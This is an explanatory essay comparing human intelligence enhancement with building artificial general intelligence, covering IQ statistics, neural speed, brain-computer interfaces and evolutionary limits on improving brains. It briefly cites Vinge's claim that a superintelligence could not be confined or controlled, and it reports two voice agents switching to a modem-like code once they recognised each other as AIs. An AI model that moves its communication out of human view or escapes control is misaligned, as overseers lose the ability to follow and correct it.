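# Is enhancing human intelligence safer than building artificial minds?

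## What are the two routes, and what would make one safer?

Cognitive enhancement, which some writers call intelligence amplification, is any intervention that raises a person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise have been. Coffee is a mild, temporary example. People who worry about artificial intelligence are mostly interested in strong enhancement, a gain of roughly 30 IQ points or more, which is enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into someone of unprecedented intelligence. They propose producing such people before, or instead of, building machines smarter than any human.

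Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. A superintelligence is a mind, biological or artificial, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The case for enhancement starts from the fear that nobody will manage this in time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024) makes a stark version of the case in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He expects AGI to destroy most of what is good in humanity's future, thinks people alive today cannot work out how to build it well, and concludes that someone should create humans who can.

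The main methods differ a good deal in kind:

- Drugs and signalling molecules change the brain's chemistry, either for a few hours or (much more speculatively) so as to bring back the learning abilities of childhood.
- A neural interface, or brain-computer interface, records signals from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both, and could link a brain to a computer, to another brain, or to distant parts of itself.
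- Adult gene editing would put variants that go with higher intelligence into the brain cells of a living person.
- Embryo selection and germline engineering act before birth: parents choose among embryos, or a laboratory starts an embryo from a cell with a chosen genome, using a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
- Neural transplantation would add a hundred million or more laboratory-grown neurons to a brain.
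- Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its mental functions, and so belongs partly to each route.
- Tools and habits of thought, from the search engine to mathematical proof, leave the brain as it is and improve what a person can do with it.

Benson-Tilsen favors germline engineering and dismisses nootropic drugs, brain training and better sleep as far too weak for the purpose. These are more judgements than findings, and he describes the numbers in his summary table of the methods as made up.

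### How rare is seven standard deviations?

An IQ score looks like a quantity, but it represents a person's rank in the population. Test makers scale the scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow the normal curve, the share of people above a score $x$ is $1 - \Phi(z)$, where $z = (x - 100)/15$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

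| SDs above the mean | IQ | People at or above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 4 | 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion ($10^9$) |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion (about $10^{12}$) |

Above the average, each additional 15 IQ points makes a person rarer by a larger factor. People above 130 are seven times rarer than people above 115, while people above 205 are almost 800 times rarer than people above 190. In a world of eight billion people, the normal curve implies about eight people above 190 and about a 1% chance that anyone is above 205.

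Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people with intelligence at 7 SD. He thinks getting through the creation of AGI will probably take philosophical work that the present population could not finish in the few decades he expects to have. He does not aim higher than 7 SD because every further change to the process that makes humans adds risk.

A small gain spread widely would instead mostly produce more people of a kind that already exists. Raising everyone's IQ by half a standard deviation would make people above 160 about seven times as common, which could matter a great deal for science.

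I would not lean hard on the figure of 205, though a reader can take the direction seriously.

No test maker could assemble a sample large enough to calibrate a score of 7 SD, so such a score is an extrapolation rather than a measurement of ability. We also don't know whether someone at 7 SD could solve problems that people at 4 SD can't, because there is no known person at that level to test.

### Amplifying people or building machines, 1956 to 1993

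The phrase "intelligence amplifier" originally meant a machine. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, argued that civilisation had grown beyond its members' understanding and that looking for cleverer people would not help. Test results showed few adults with IQs over 150 and none over 200, and Ashby concluded that human intellect is limited, as human muscle is. The Romans, he wrote, could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real gain came when Watt tapped a source of power outside the body. A workman in 1956 commanded a thousand horsepower while supplying about a tenth of one himself, and the same ratio applied to thinking would give an "I.Q of a million".

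The table above weakens one step in this argument. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 SD above the mean, or about 1 person in 76 billion, so a sample of tested adults would contain nobody at that level whether or not brains have a hard limit there. The absence of such people from the data therefore doesn't show what a deliberately altered brain could do.

Ashby's amplifier works by selection. He argued that random processes can generate every possible answer, and that intelligence lies in picking the right one. Picking can happen in two stages. A man who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection, and his secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory. Similarly, a designer can specify a few conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and couple the economy to a machine that keeps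 disturbing it until the conditions hold. Ashby's small working model, the Homeostat, tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until its four needles came to rest at the centre.

This design also has a simple version of the alignment problem. The machine stops when the listed conditions hold, and nothing protects what the designer cared about but left off the list. Ashby worried about how long the search would take and devoted the second half of his paper to that problem.

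Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He had timed his own working days in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating or plotting graphs. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the end. He guessed that the partnership would last about fifteen years, but said it might be ten or five hundred.

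Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, took a similar position and gave a stronger reason for it. He thought that a given person's effectiveness had "little likelihood of being intelligence limited", and that better tools, language, methods and training could increase it. He tied a pencil to a brick and showed that the same person wrote more slowly and less precisely with it than with an ordinary pencil. Engelbart eventually accepted Ashby's term, on the understanding that it did not imply any attempt to raise native human intelligence. He and Benson-Tilsen disagree on this point. If tools are the bottleneck, there is little reason to alter the brain, unless some problems can't be solved without a better one.

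The statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

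Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted that passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be anyone's tool, he wrote, and neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would control it. He listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close human-computer interfaces, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He thought amplifying human intelligence was "a much easier road" than pure AI because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. That it may be easier doesn't show that it is safer, and most of the projects Vinge went on to suggest were better software and networks for ordinary brains.

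Benson-Tilsen recommends the option that Ashby set aside in 1956, raising the ability of people themselves. They are answering different questions. Ashby asked where the most problem-solving power could come from, and he may well have been right about that, but he didn't show that the most powerful source is safe.

### Three claims that people run together

"Enhancement is safer than AI" can mean any of these:

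1. An enhanced person is safer than an equally capable AI.
2. Enhancing people first lowers the total risk.
3. Enhancement can replace AI, or keep up with it.

Suppose a clinic raises the IQ of a thousand gifted people by 30 points each, and all of them stay as decent as they were. Most then take jobs at AI companies, which offer the best pay and the most interesting problems, and superintelligence arrives five years sooner with alignment no further along. These people are safer than equally capable AIs would be, but they still raise the total risk by speeding up the development of machines that surpass them.

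Supporting the claim about equally capable minds would require comparing enhanced people and AI systems at the same level of ability. There is a long record of how often very able people do serious harm, but it covers only the natural range of ability. It also doesn't cover value drift, a change in what a mind cares about that it would not have endorsed beforehand, which an enhancement treatment might cause. For AI systems, we would need to know how they behave when they have real power and nobody is checking.

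If that claim is false, a genius-level AI might behave better than an enhanced person, since engineers can inspect it, rerun it on the same test and retrain it, and they can't do any of this to a person. A few of the enhanced people might also turn out to be criminals, and machines might overtake all of them within twenty years. Enhancing them could still have been worth it if, in that time, a few dozen of them worked out how to align the machines that came next. Benson-Tilsen rests his case on this hope, which doesn't require enhanced people to stay ahead of machines.

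The comparison in that case is between two futures, and a little algebra helps. Let $a_0$ be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe if nobody undergoes enhancement, $h$ the probability that an enhancement programme causes one first, and $a_1$ the probability that AI causes one after the programme has gone ahead without disaster. Enhancing first lowers the total risk only if

$$h + (1 - h)\,a_1 < a_0.$$

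With the invented numbers $a_0$ = 20%, $h$ = 1% and $a_1$ = 19.5%, the left side comes to 20.3%, so the programme slightly increases the total risk, even though enhancement is twenty times less dangerous than AI. If $a_1$ falls to 15%, the total drops to about 16% and the programme is clearly worth having. The result depends mostly on how much enhancement changes the risk from AI. That in turn depends on its differential effect, which is the extent to which it speeds up protective work more than dangerous work. Useful evidence would show what enhanced people would choose to work on, when they would be ready to start, and whether the research behind enhancement would also help people build AI.

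The claim about replacing AI can also be true by itself. Neural interfaces could become so good that their users match any machine anyone can build, and companies lose interest in AGI. But one government might control the surgery and reserve it for its officers. The operation might dull sympathy as a side effect, and rival governments might rush out cruder versions, starting a new arms race. People would have kept up with AI and even replaced it, but the enhanced people would be no safer than the machines would have been.

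Supporting this claim would require evidence about how much ability a method adds, whether it can keep adding more, and how its cost compares with getting the same work from software. It would also require evidence about incentives. Vinge argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. If he was right, companies would build AGI even if there were many very able people.

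### Risk to the enhanced person and risk to everyone else

A treatment can endanger the person who receives it, other people, or both. For the recipient, Benson-Tilsen notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, that gene editors damage DNA, and that adding neurons would take complex and risky surgery. A baby cannot consent to germline engineering. For everyone else, he worries that a partly successful brain emulation could be a major advance towards AGI, without the size limit that a skull imposes, and that the resulting mind might have distorted or alien values.

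A method that poses one of these dangers may not pose the others. A botched implant could ruin one person's life without endangering anyone else. Emulating a volunteer who has already died would require no surgery on a living patient, but Benson-Tilsen rates emulation as riskier than methods that start from a normal human brain.

Medical evidence mostly covers risks to the patient. A trial with two hundred participants can measure rates of infection and stroke, but it cannot show whether the technique brings AGI closer or what its users will do with their new abilities ten years later. A regulator could therefore have good grounds to approve an implant without knowing whether it endangers other people. The two risks overlap when a technique damages judgement or sympathy, which would harm the patient and could harm many others if the patient were more capable than everyone around them. People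 who ask whether enhancement is safer than building artificial minds usually mean the danger to everyone else. The danger to the patient still affects the answer, because it limits who will volunteer and what doctors may ethically attempt, and so how soon any enhanced people could exist.

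## Does the slowness of neurons limit what a brain can think?

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its output fibre, the axon. At the far end, the signal crosses junctions called synapses, where chemicals make the next cells more or less likely to fire. A computer chip's circuits complete one small operation per tick of a clock. The chip is far faster on every ordinary measure of speed. The electronics figures below are rounded and typical of current hardware.

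| | Brain | Electronics | Electronics faster by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per second | A few in an average cortical neuron, up to 1,000 in the fastest | 3 billion clock ticks | 3 million to 1 billion times |
| Delay at one junction | 0.5 to 1 millisecond at a synapse | 10 picoseconds at a logic gate | 100 million times |
| Signal speed | 1 to 150 metres a second | 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre | 1 million to 200 million times |

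A processor does less in one clock cycle than a neuron does in one spike. A cortical neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, and a processor may need thousands of operations to imitate that. Even after a generous allowance for this, the speed gap is very large.

### A year of thought in 31 seconds

Yudkowsky (2008), a theorist of AI risk, made the best-known argument from these numbers in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at 150 metres a second, a two-millionth of the speed of light. Each synaptic operation uses more than a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for an irreversible step of computation. So physics permits a device that does the work of a brain a million times faster without being smaller or colder. A human mind running on that device would get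 through a year of thought in about 31 seconds, and a thousand years in under nine hours.

The energy premise holds up. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026), a speculative paper on the physics of systems that measure themselves, puts the minimum energy needed to rewrite a bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. At that minimum, a 20-watt brain could rewrite 78 billion bits per neuron every second, while an average cortical neuron fires only a few times per second.

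Going from fast components to fast thought takes one more assumption. If a thought needs $n$ steps that must follow one another, and each step takes time $t$, the thought takes

$$T = n\,t.$$

Making $t$ a million times smaller makes $T$ a million times smaller only if $n$ stays the same. Yudkowsky's accelerated human is assumed to meet this condition, since the device runs the same computation on faster parts. An AI system built on other principles might need far more or far fewer steps than a person to do the same work.

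Thinking is also only part of most jobs. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes an AI that emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, some of which deliver within 72 hours. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, that wait would last 8,200 subjective years. Computer engineers express the limit as Amdahl's law: if a share $p$ of a job speeds up by a factor $s$ and the rest does not, the whole job speeds up by

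$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

When thinking takes up 90% of a research project and waiting takes up the rest, a million-fold faster thinker finishes about ten times sooner.

### The 100-step constraint

Feldman and Ballard (1982), in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, argued that because neurons are slow, the brain must perform a vast number of operations in parallel at each step. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, yet people recognise a face or name an object within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for no more than about a hundred sequential steps. Nobody can write an ordinary program that recognises a face in a hundred instructions.

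Vision is the clearest case of parallel processing in the brain. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), the eye sends the brain about a million signals at once. The primary visual cortex then processes them in roughly 10,000 modules of about 100,000 neurons each, and each module handles its own small patch of the scene.

Many slow parts working in parallel can finish a task sooner than a fast processor that does one operation at a time. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 650,000 units in eight layers, and the units within a layer can all be computed at once. A machine with a separate part for every unit, as slow as neurons, that needs 5 milliseconds per layer would classify an image in 40 milliseconds. The network needs roughly 700 million multiplications per image, so a processor doing a billion per second,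 one after another, would take 0.7 seconds. The parallel machine would be about 17 times faster, although each of its steps takes five million times as long.

But computers now have the advantage of parallelism too. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, but says there is no canonical figure because researchers disagree about which neural events to count. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. It draws up to 700 watts, 35 times what a brain uses, but AI companies can buy the extra electricity.

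Parallelism also does little to speed up work in which each step needs the result of the one before. A calculation with a trillion such steps would take 158 years at 5 milliseconds a step, but under six minutes on a 3-gigahertz chip that did one step per clock cycle. In such cases slow neurons do limit what a person can think, because no one lives long enough to finish. Mathematicians can avoid some of these calculations by finding a method with fewer steps (a smaller $n$).

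### How much faster do AI systems work?

Language models offer a rough test of the million-fold argument. A commercial model in 2026 commonly produces about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about 75 words. A very fast typist produces two words a second, so the model is nearly 40 times faster, far less than a million.

The chip uses the rest of its speed advantage on extra steps. The typist takes half a second per word, enough time for about 100 neural steps of 5 milliseconds each. A chip running at 1.5 billion ticks a second uses 20 million ticks per word. Each tick is more than seven million times shorter than a neural step, but the chip takes 200,000 times as many steps.

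A copying test favors the human, because people compose much more slowly than they type. Someone who writes 500 words of a report in an hour is about 540 times slower than the model. But a model loses some of this lead when it reasons at length before answering, and one that works as an agent also has to wait for programs to run and web pages to load. A benchmark that rates AI systems by how many hours a task would take a skilled person doesn't show how much faster they are, because it measures the difficulty of the work and leaves out how long the machine took. Models now write tens to hundreds of times faster than people, but their advantage on whole jobs is smaller and more variable. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which gets more work done without speeding up any single chain of thought.

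Machines are already too fast for a fair contest with people when speed of action alone decides the outcome. Zheng and Meister note that when programs play people at the strategy game StarCraft through the same controls, organisers limit the programs to a rate of action that a human can sustain. Human language can also slow machines down when they communicate with each other. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to a modem-like code after each confirmed that the other was an AI.

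### Where "10 bits a second" comes from

Zheng and Meister, who are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, measured the speed of the whole person instead of the parts. They begin with a task, because a task settles which differences in behaviour count. Pressing a different key changes the typist's text, while pressing the same key a millisecond later doesn't. The information rate is then

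$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C),$$

taken over one second. Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about what the person will do, measured in bits, and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. When someone performs without errors, that second term is zero.

An advanced typist copying a manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. Twenty-six equally likely letters would carry 4.7 bits each, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit. So:

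$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

Meister described the result to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, as a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

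To test whether slow fingers explain the low figure, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder took in the pattern in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. Memory champions reach about 5 bits a second for binary digits and 18 for a shuffled deck of cards. Reading reaches 28 to 45, and speech in 17 languages averages 39, though Zheng and Meister think the speech figure includes some redundancy. Ten bits a second is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

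The senses take in far more information than the typist puts out. One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the 6 million cones of one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion, roughly a hundred million times as much as the typist.

Slow neurons don't explain this gap. A cortical neuron that fires a few times a second, at about 2 bits per spike, transmits around 10 bits a second by itself, as much as the typist does. A shortage of neurons doesn't explain the gap either. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of simple decision-making, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains.

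Zheng and Meister find instead that people think deliberately about only one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one by one, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a huge advantage. They suggest that brains first evolved to steer a body that could only be in one place, and that abstract thinking inherited this limit. They acknowledge that nobody has identified the neural bottleneck that causes it. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and called their inability to do so "a deep mystery".

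An architectural limit might be easier for enhancement to change than the chemistry of a synapse, but it's hard to design a treatment for a bottleneck nobody can find.

### Does output measure thought?

In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) make the most direct published criticism of the estimate, that it leaves out most of what the brain does. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate cognition but not for the unconscious control of movement, which on this view engages most neurons in the central nervous system. Walking across a room without falling, for example, takes a great deal of computation that the typist's 10 bits don't include. But the criticism leaves the claim about conscious work nearly intact, and Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

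More seriously, a low output rate is compatible with any quality of thought. A grandmaster might take three minutes to choose among 30 legal moves. If the moves are counted as equally likely, the choice carries 4.9 bits, which over 180 seconds is 0.03 bits a second. A beginner who picks a move in ten seconds produces 0.5 bits a second, eighteen times the grandmaster's rate, but loses the game. A mathematician might spend a decade working out that the answer to a question is "yes". The rate measures how quickly a person can affect the outside world, but it is a poor guide to how much work went into each decision.

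People might also have ideas faster than they can express them. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the existing estimates can't rule this out, because they all come from people acting through ordinary bodies and devices. Jiang suspects that any such difference is not very large. When a skilled solver turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the grip, finger movements and corrections by touch are intricate, but they all carry out one choice, and the solver makes only a few such choices each second. The speedcubing record is consistent with Jiang's suspicion, since the rate stayed the same when solvers were memorising a cube, which involves almost no movement. But memorising a cube isn't the same as having ideas, and nobody has measured how fast people have ideas.

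Researchers also count learning in different ways. Zheng and Meister count what a person could later report, and calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would end up with less than 4 gigabytes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun counts what arrives through the eyes. Xie and Alanwar cite his estimate that a four-year-old has already taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes this way, 250,000 times as much.

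The gap would matter less if unreported experience left little trace, as Zheng and Meister believe. They point to kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex changed, but learning the new range of angles amounts to about 2 bits. This example is striking, but it is weak evidence for a claim about everything a child learns by looking.

### Skull, energy and wiring

If neurons can't go faster, a brain could in principle have more of them, or its existing neurons could be more active. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in a volume of roughly 1.4 litres, and it uses about 20 watts.

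The brain's energy use is the easiest limit to overstate. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day, which was hard for a foraging ancestor to spare but which most people today can get from a sandwich. People could easily eat enough to run a brain at double the power. But blood would have to deliver the extra fuel and carry off the extra heat, and the brain's vessels evolved for the present load.

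Wiring is a harder limit to overcome. Xie and Alanwar report that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. They add that an axon's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate. Doubling the rate of every axon would therefore quadruple the space they take up, and the skull has no room for that.

A related problem is that adding neurons makes the brain more sparsely connected unless each neuron forms more connections. Each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has, on average, somewhere between 1,200 and 12,000 connections, a tiny fraction of the possible number. If the number of neurons doubled and each kept the same number of connections, each would connect to half as large a share of the brain. Keeping that share constant would take four times as many synapses in total.

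Signals also take longer to travel farther. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet Jiang notes that their rhythms have about the same frequencies. The neuroscientists Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer propose that a small population of thick, fast axons makes up for the longer paths in big brains. An enlarged human brain would presumably need more of these axons, which take up more room than thin ones.

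Computers face the same trade-off, but at much larger sizes. A signal moving at 10 metres a second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light in a fibre crosses a 100-metre hall in half a microsecond, which is 20,000 times faster. That delay still lasts 1,500 cycles of a 3-gigahertz clock, so engineers place chips that work closely together side by side. Even so, signals can cross a warehouse-sized machine in less time than they take to travel between the two halves of a human brain.

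### What could an implant speed up?

An implant can bypass a damaged body, which is a large gain for someone who can't move or speak, even at modest speeds. Zheng and Meister cite two devices, both slower than a healthy typist. One decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and the other decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute.

The hope that implants will help healthy people depends on thought being faster than speech or typing. Elon Musk has said that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is meant to solve a "bandwidth problem", because fingers are too slow for a partnership with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second and that he could just use a telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount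 of neural engineering" could get past that limit. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on a healthy person with a very good implant. Jiang expects more electrodes to reduce errors and shorten the delay between intention and action, but to have much less effect on how quickly the next intention forms.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that people make decisions at a low rate, but warns that this doesn't mean a crude device would be enough. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate only a few characters long. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes high-resolution implants, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He is still right, but his point is about how well a device can read the brain, and he doesn't suggest that the brain would think any faster.

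An implant could also carry signals between distant parts of the brain by wire. Suppose a half-second thought includes ten long-distance signals in sequence, each taking 10 milliseconds. Making all ten instantaneous would cut the thought to 0.4 seconds, a 25% increase in speed. The gain would be no larger because the synapses and cells that handle the rest of the thought would be no faster.

Handing work to a computer could help much more. If a machine had instantly done the preparation that filled 85 per cent of Licklider's thinking time, he could have done nearly seven times as much, without surgery. An implant could add a faster way to ask the computer questions and receive answers. A 50-bit question takes five seconds to type at 10 bits a second, and an implant might save most of that if the user had already fully formed the question. A 300-word reply, or about 1,500 bits, takes between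 33 and 54 seconds to read at normal speeds. Delivering it to the brain in a millisecond would save that time only if the user could understand it faster than people now read, and comprehension already suffers when people skim.

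## Why is an evolved brain harder to improve than software?

The human brain is hard to improve because natural selection has already had millions of years to try out changes to it. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) stated this idea as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence rises sharply after an operation and then collapses.

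The argument uses "fitness" in the biologist's sense, meaning success in leaving surviving descendants. It runs like this:

1. Other things being equal, more intelligent ancestors left more descendants.
2. If a simple mutation had raised intelligence at no cost to fitness, it would probably have turned up in someone, and natural selection would have spread it.
3. So any simple change that would still raise human intelligence is one that selection had the chance to spread and didn't.
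4. Such a change therefore probably carried a cost to fitness.

Each step of the argument can fail. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* raises the possibility that extra intelligence stopped increasing evolutionary fitness at some level. A useful mutation may never have occurred, or may have occurred too recently to spread. The argument also concerns only "simple" changes, so it has little force against one that needs fifty coordinated mutations. Yudkowsky compares his law to Murphy's Law, which engineers plan around without taking it literally, and warns that it "can't be outwitted by accident".

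The conclusion is also about descendants, and a change that would have cost a forager some children might suit a person today very well.

### Three ways round the law

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the same idea into a test for proposed enhancements. They ask of each one, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody has a good answer, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer, none of which requires human engineers to be cleverer than evolution.

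Some of the trade-offs that limited brain size during human evolution have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in a newborn, so a mother had to find more food to support extra brain tissue. The baby's head also had to fit through a birth canal that couldn't widen much in a species that walks upright. Today food is plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a large-headed baby by caesarean section. A treatment that made the brain grow slightly more before birth would therefore pass the test, since these limits explain why people didn't evolve that way and have since weakened. It might not add much intelligence, though. Bostrom and Sandberg put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.33, which means size accounts for roughly 11% of the variation between people.

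Drugs that reduce the need for sleep don't pass this test so easily. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does. Until someone does, we can't tell whether going without it is less harmful now than it was when our ancestors evolved.

**Different values.** Natural selection favors genes that leave more copies, whatever their carriers want. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update of the earlier chapter, counts contraception as an enhancement because it gives people more control over reproduction. Unsurprisingly, humans never evolved a way to switch off their own fertility. Yudkowsky reasoned in the same way about mental stamina. Boredom and burnout may have kept our ancestors from spending years on work that didn't help them reproduce, but a mathematician might gladly lose both. This account of why boredom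 evolved is a guess, but it is the right kind of explanation for why evolution hasn't already given us more stamina.

A difference in values can't explain why human eyes aren't sharper, because people want good eyesight and it also helped their ancestors survive. The same goes for intelligence if the first premise is true, except where more intelligence would have meant giving up something that people now value less, such as a very large family.

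Evolution couldn't make some improvements because natural selection proceeds by small steps, each of which has to do well enough to spread. The appendix may be an example. An infected appendix often killed people before surgery existed, so our ancestors might have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, which would have stopped it from gradually shrinking away. A surgeon can remove the whole organ at once. Yudkowsky hoped the brain could be improved in a similar way, through a set of changes that each do harm alone but compensate for one another. Designers could make all of these changes at once if they knew which ones to make.

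Evolution may also have had too little time to spread some beneficial mutations. Bostrom and colleagues report that a recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed.

Having a tool that evolution lacked doesn't by itself explain why evolution hasn't already made the same improvement. No animal can grow a silicon chip, but our ancestors could have evolved faster mental arithmetic using ordinary neurons, so someone who proposes a calculating implant still has to explain why they didn't. The likely explanation is a changed trade-off, since foragers had little use for long division.

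A proposal that passes the test is worth trying but may still fail. In 2021 Bostrom and colleagues wrote that adjusting appetite to a world full of food ought to be feasible, yet heavy investment had brought limited success. That year, American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss, after a trial in which patients lost about 15% of their body weight. The test had pointed to a real opportunity, but nobody could have used it to choose the drug.

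### Some people already have better brains

Natural variation is the most direct evidence that an average brain is not at the limit of what human biology allows. People with IQs above 130 have human skulls, eat ordinary food and think with the same slow neurons as everyone else.

Algernon's law is compatible with this. New mutations arise in every generation, many of them slightly harmful, and selection removes them slowly, so everyone carries some. A genome with fewer harmful mutations might produce a better brain without any trade-off. The *Overview* therefore lists stronger selection than nature ever applied as one way around the law.

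It also describes the living population as seven billion natural experiments. Researchers can learn from them which genomes tend to go with high ability, but not how to build a brain that has it. Parents can use a genetic score to choose between embryos without knowing what any of the variants do, but the score is little help to a surgeon trying to improve the brain of a forty-year-old.

### Parts that evolved together

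Rebuilding an adult's brain is also hard in practice because no documentation explains which features are essential and which are leftovers. Any changes would have to be made to the only copy while the patient is using it.

Yudkowsky's 1996 proposal illustrates the difficulty. He wanted to strengthen one mental ability by stimulating it continuously through an implant, preferably in childhood, so that it would take over neurons from its neighbours. "Paul gets more neurons, Peter gets less," he wrote. He expected side effects, because the rest of the mind may depend on the usual division of resources, and he admitted that there was basically no way to predict them. He therefore proposed testing the implant in chimpanzees for a year and then, with the children's informed consent, in children. No ethics board would approve this, and a year of testing in chimpanzees would reveal very little about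 how the implant would affect a child's mathematical ability.

Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7, may show what can happen when the balance between parts of the brain changes. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and show little fear of strangers. Many speak fluently but never master simple arithmetic. The back of their cortex is unusually small, while the frontal lobes are closer to normal size. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that frontal signals therefore dominate, directing the child's attention towards people and speech. If he is right, enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes might change their personality as well as their reasoning. But the missing stretch contains more than two dozen genes, so relative size may have little to do with these traits. Careful testing also shows that the children's language is weaker than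 it first sounds.

Brains evidently tolerate the kinds of disturbance that our ancestors often met. Except for identical twins, every child has a combination of genetic variants that has never existed before, and nearly all of the resulting brains work. Many people also recover lost abilities after a stroke, as other parts of the brain take over. But this tolerance is little reassurance about adding a hundred million transplanted neurons, which no ancestor's brain ever had to accommodate. The uncertainty also grows as changes accumulate, since twenty modifications can interact in 190 pairs.

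### What engineers can do to a network

The artificial neural networks behind today's AI systems are computer files, and this makes them much easier to experiment on.

| Operation | Artificial neural network | Living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Exact copies for the price of storage | No method exists; identical twins have different memories and wiring |
| Pause | Stops between two steps and resumes unchanged | Anaesthesia suspends awareness, but the cells keep working and changing |
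| Inspect | Engineers can read every number, though they can't interpret most of them | Implants reach fewer than 10,000 points; scanners blur together hundreds of thousands of neurons |
| Edit | Any number, to any value | Drugs spread widely, and surgery can't reset a chosen set of synapses |
| Test in parallel | Thousands of copies that differ in one respect | Different people, who differ in countless respects |
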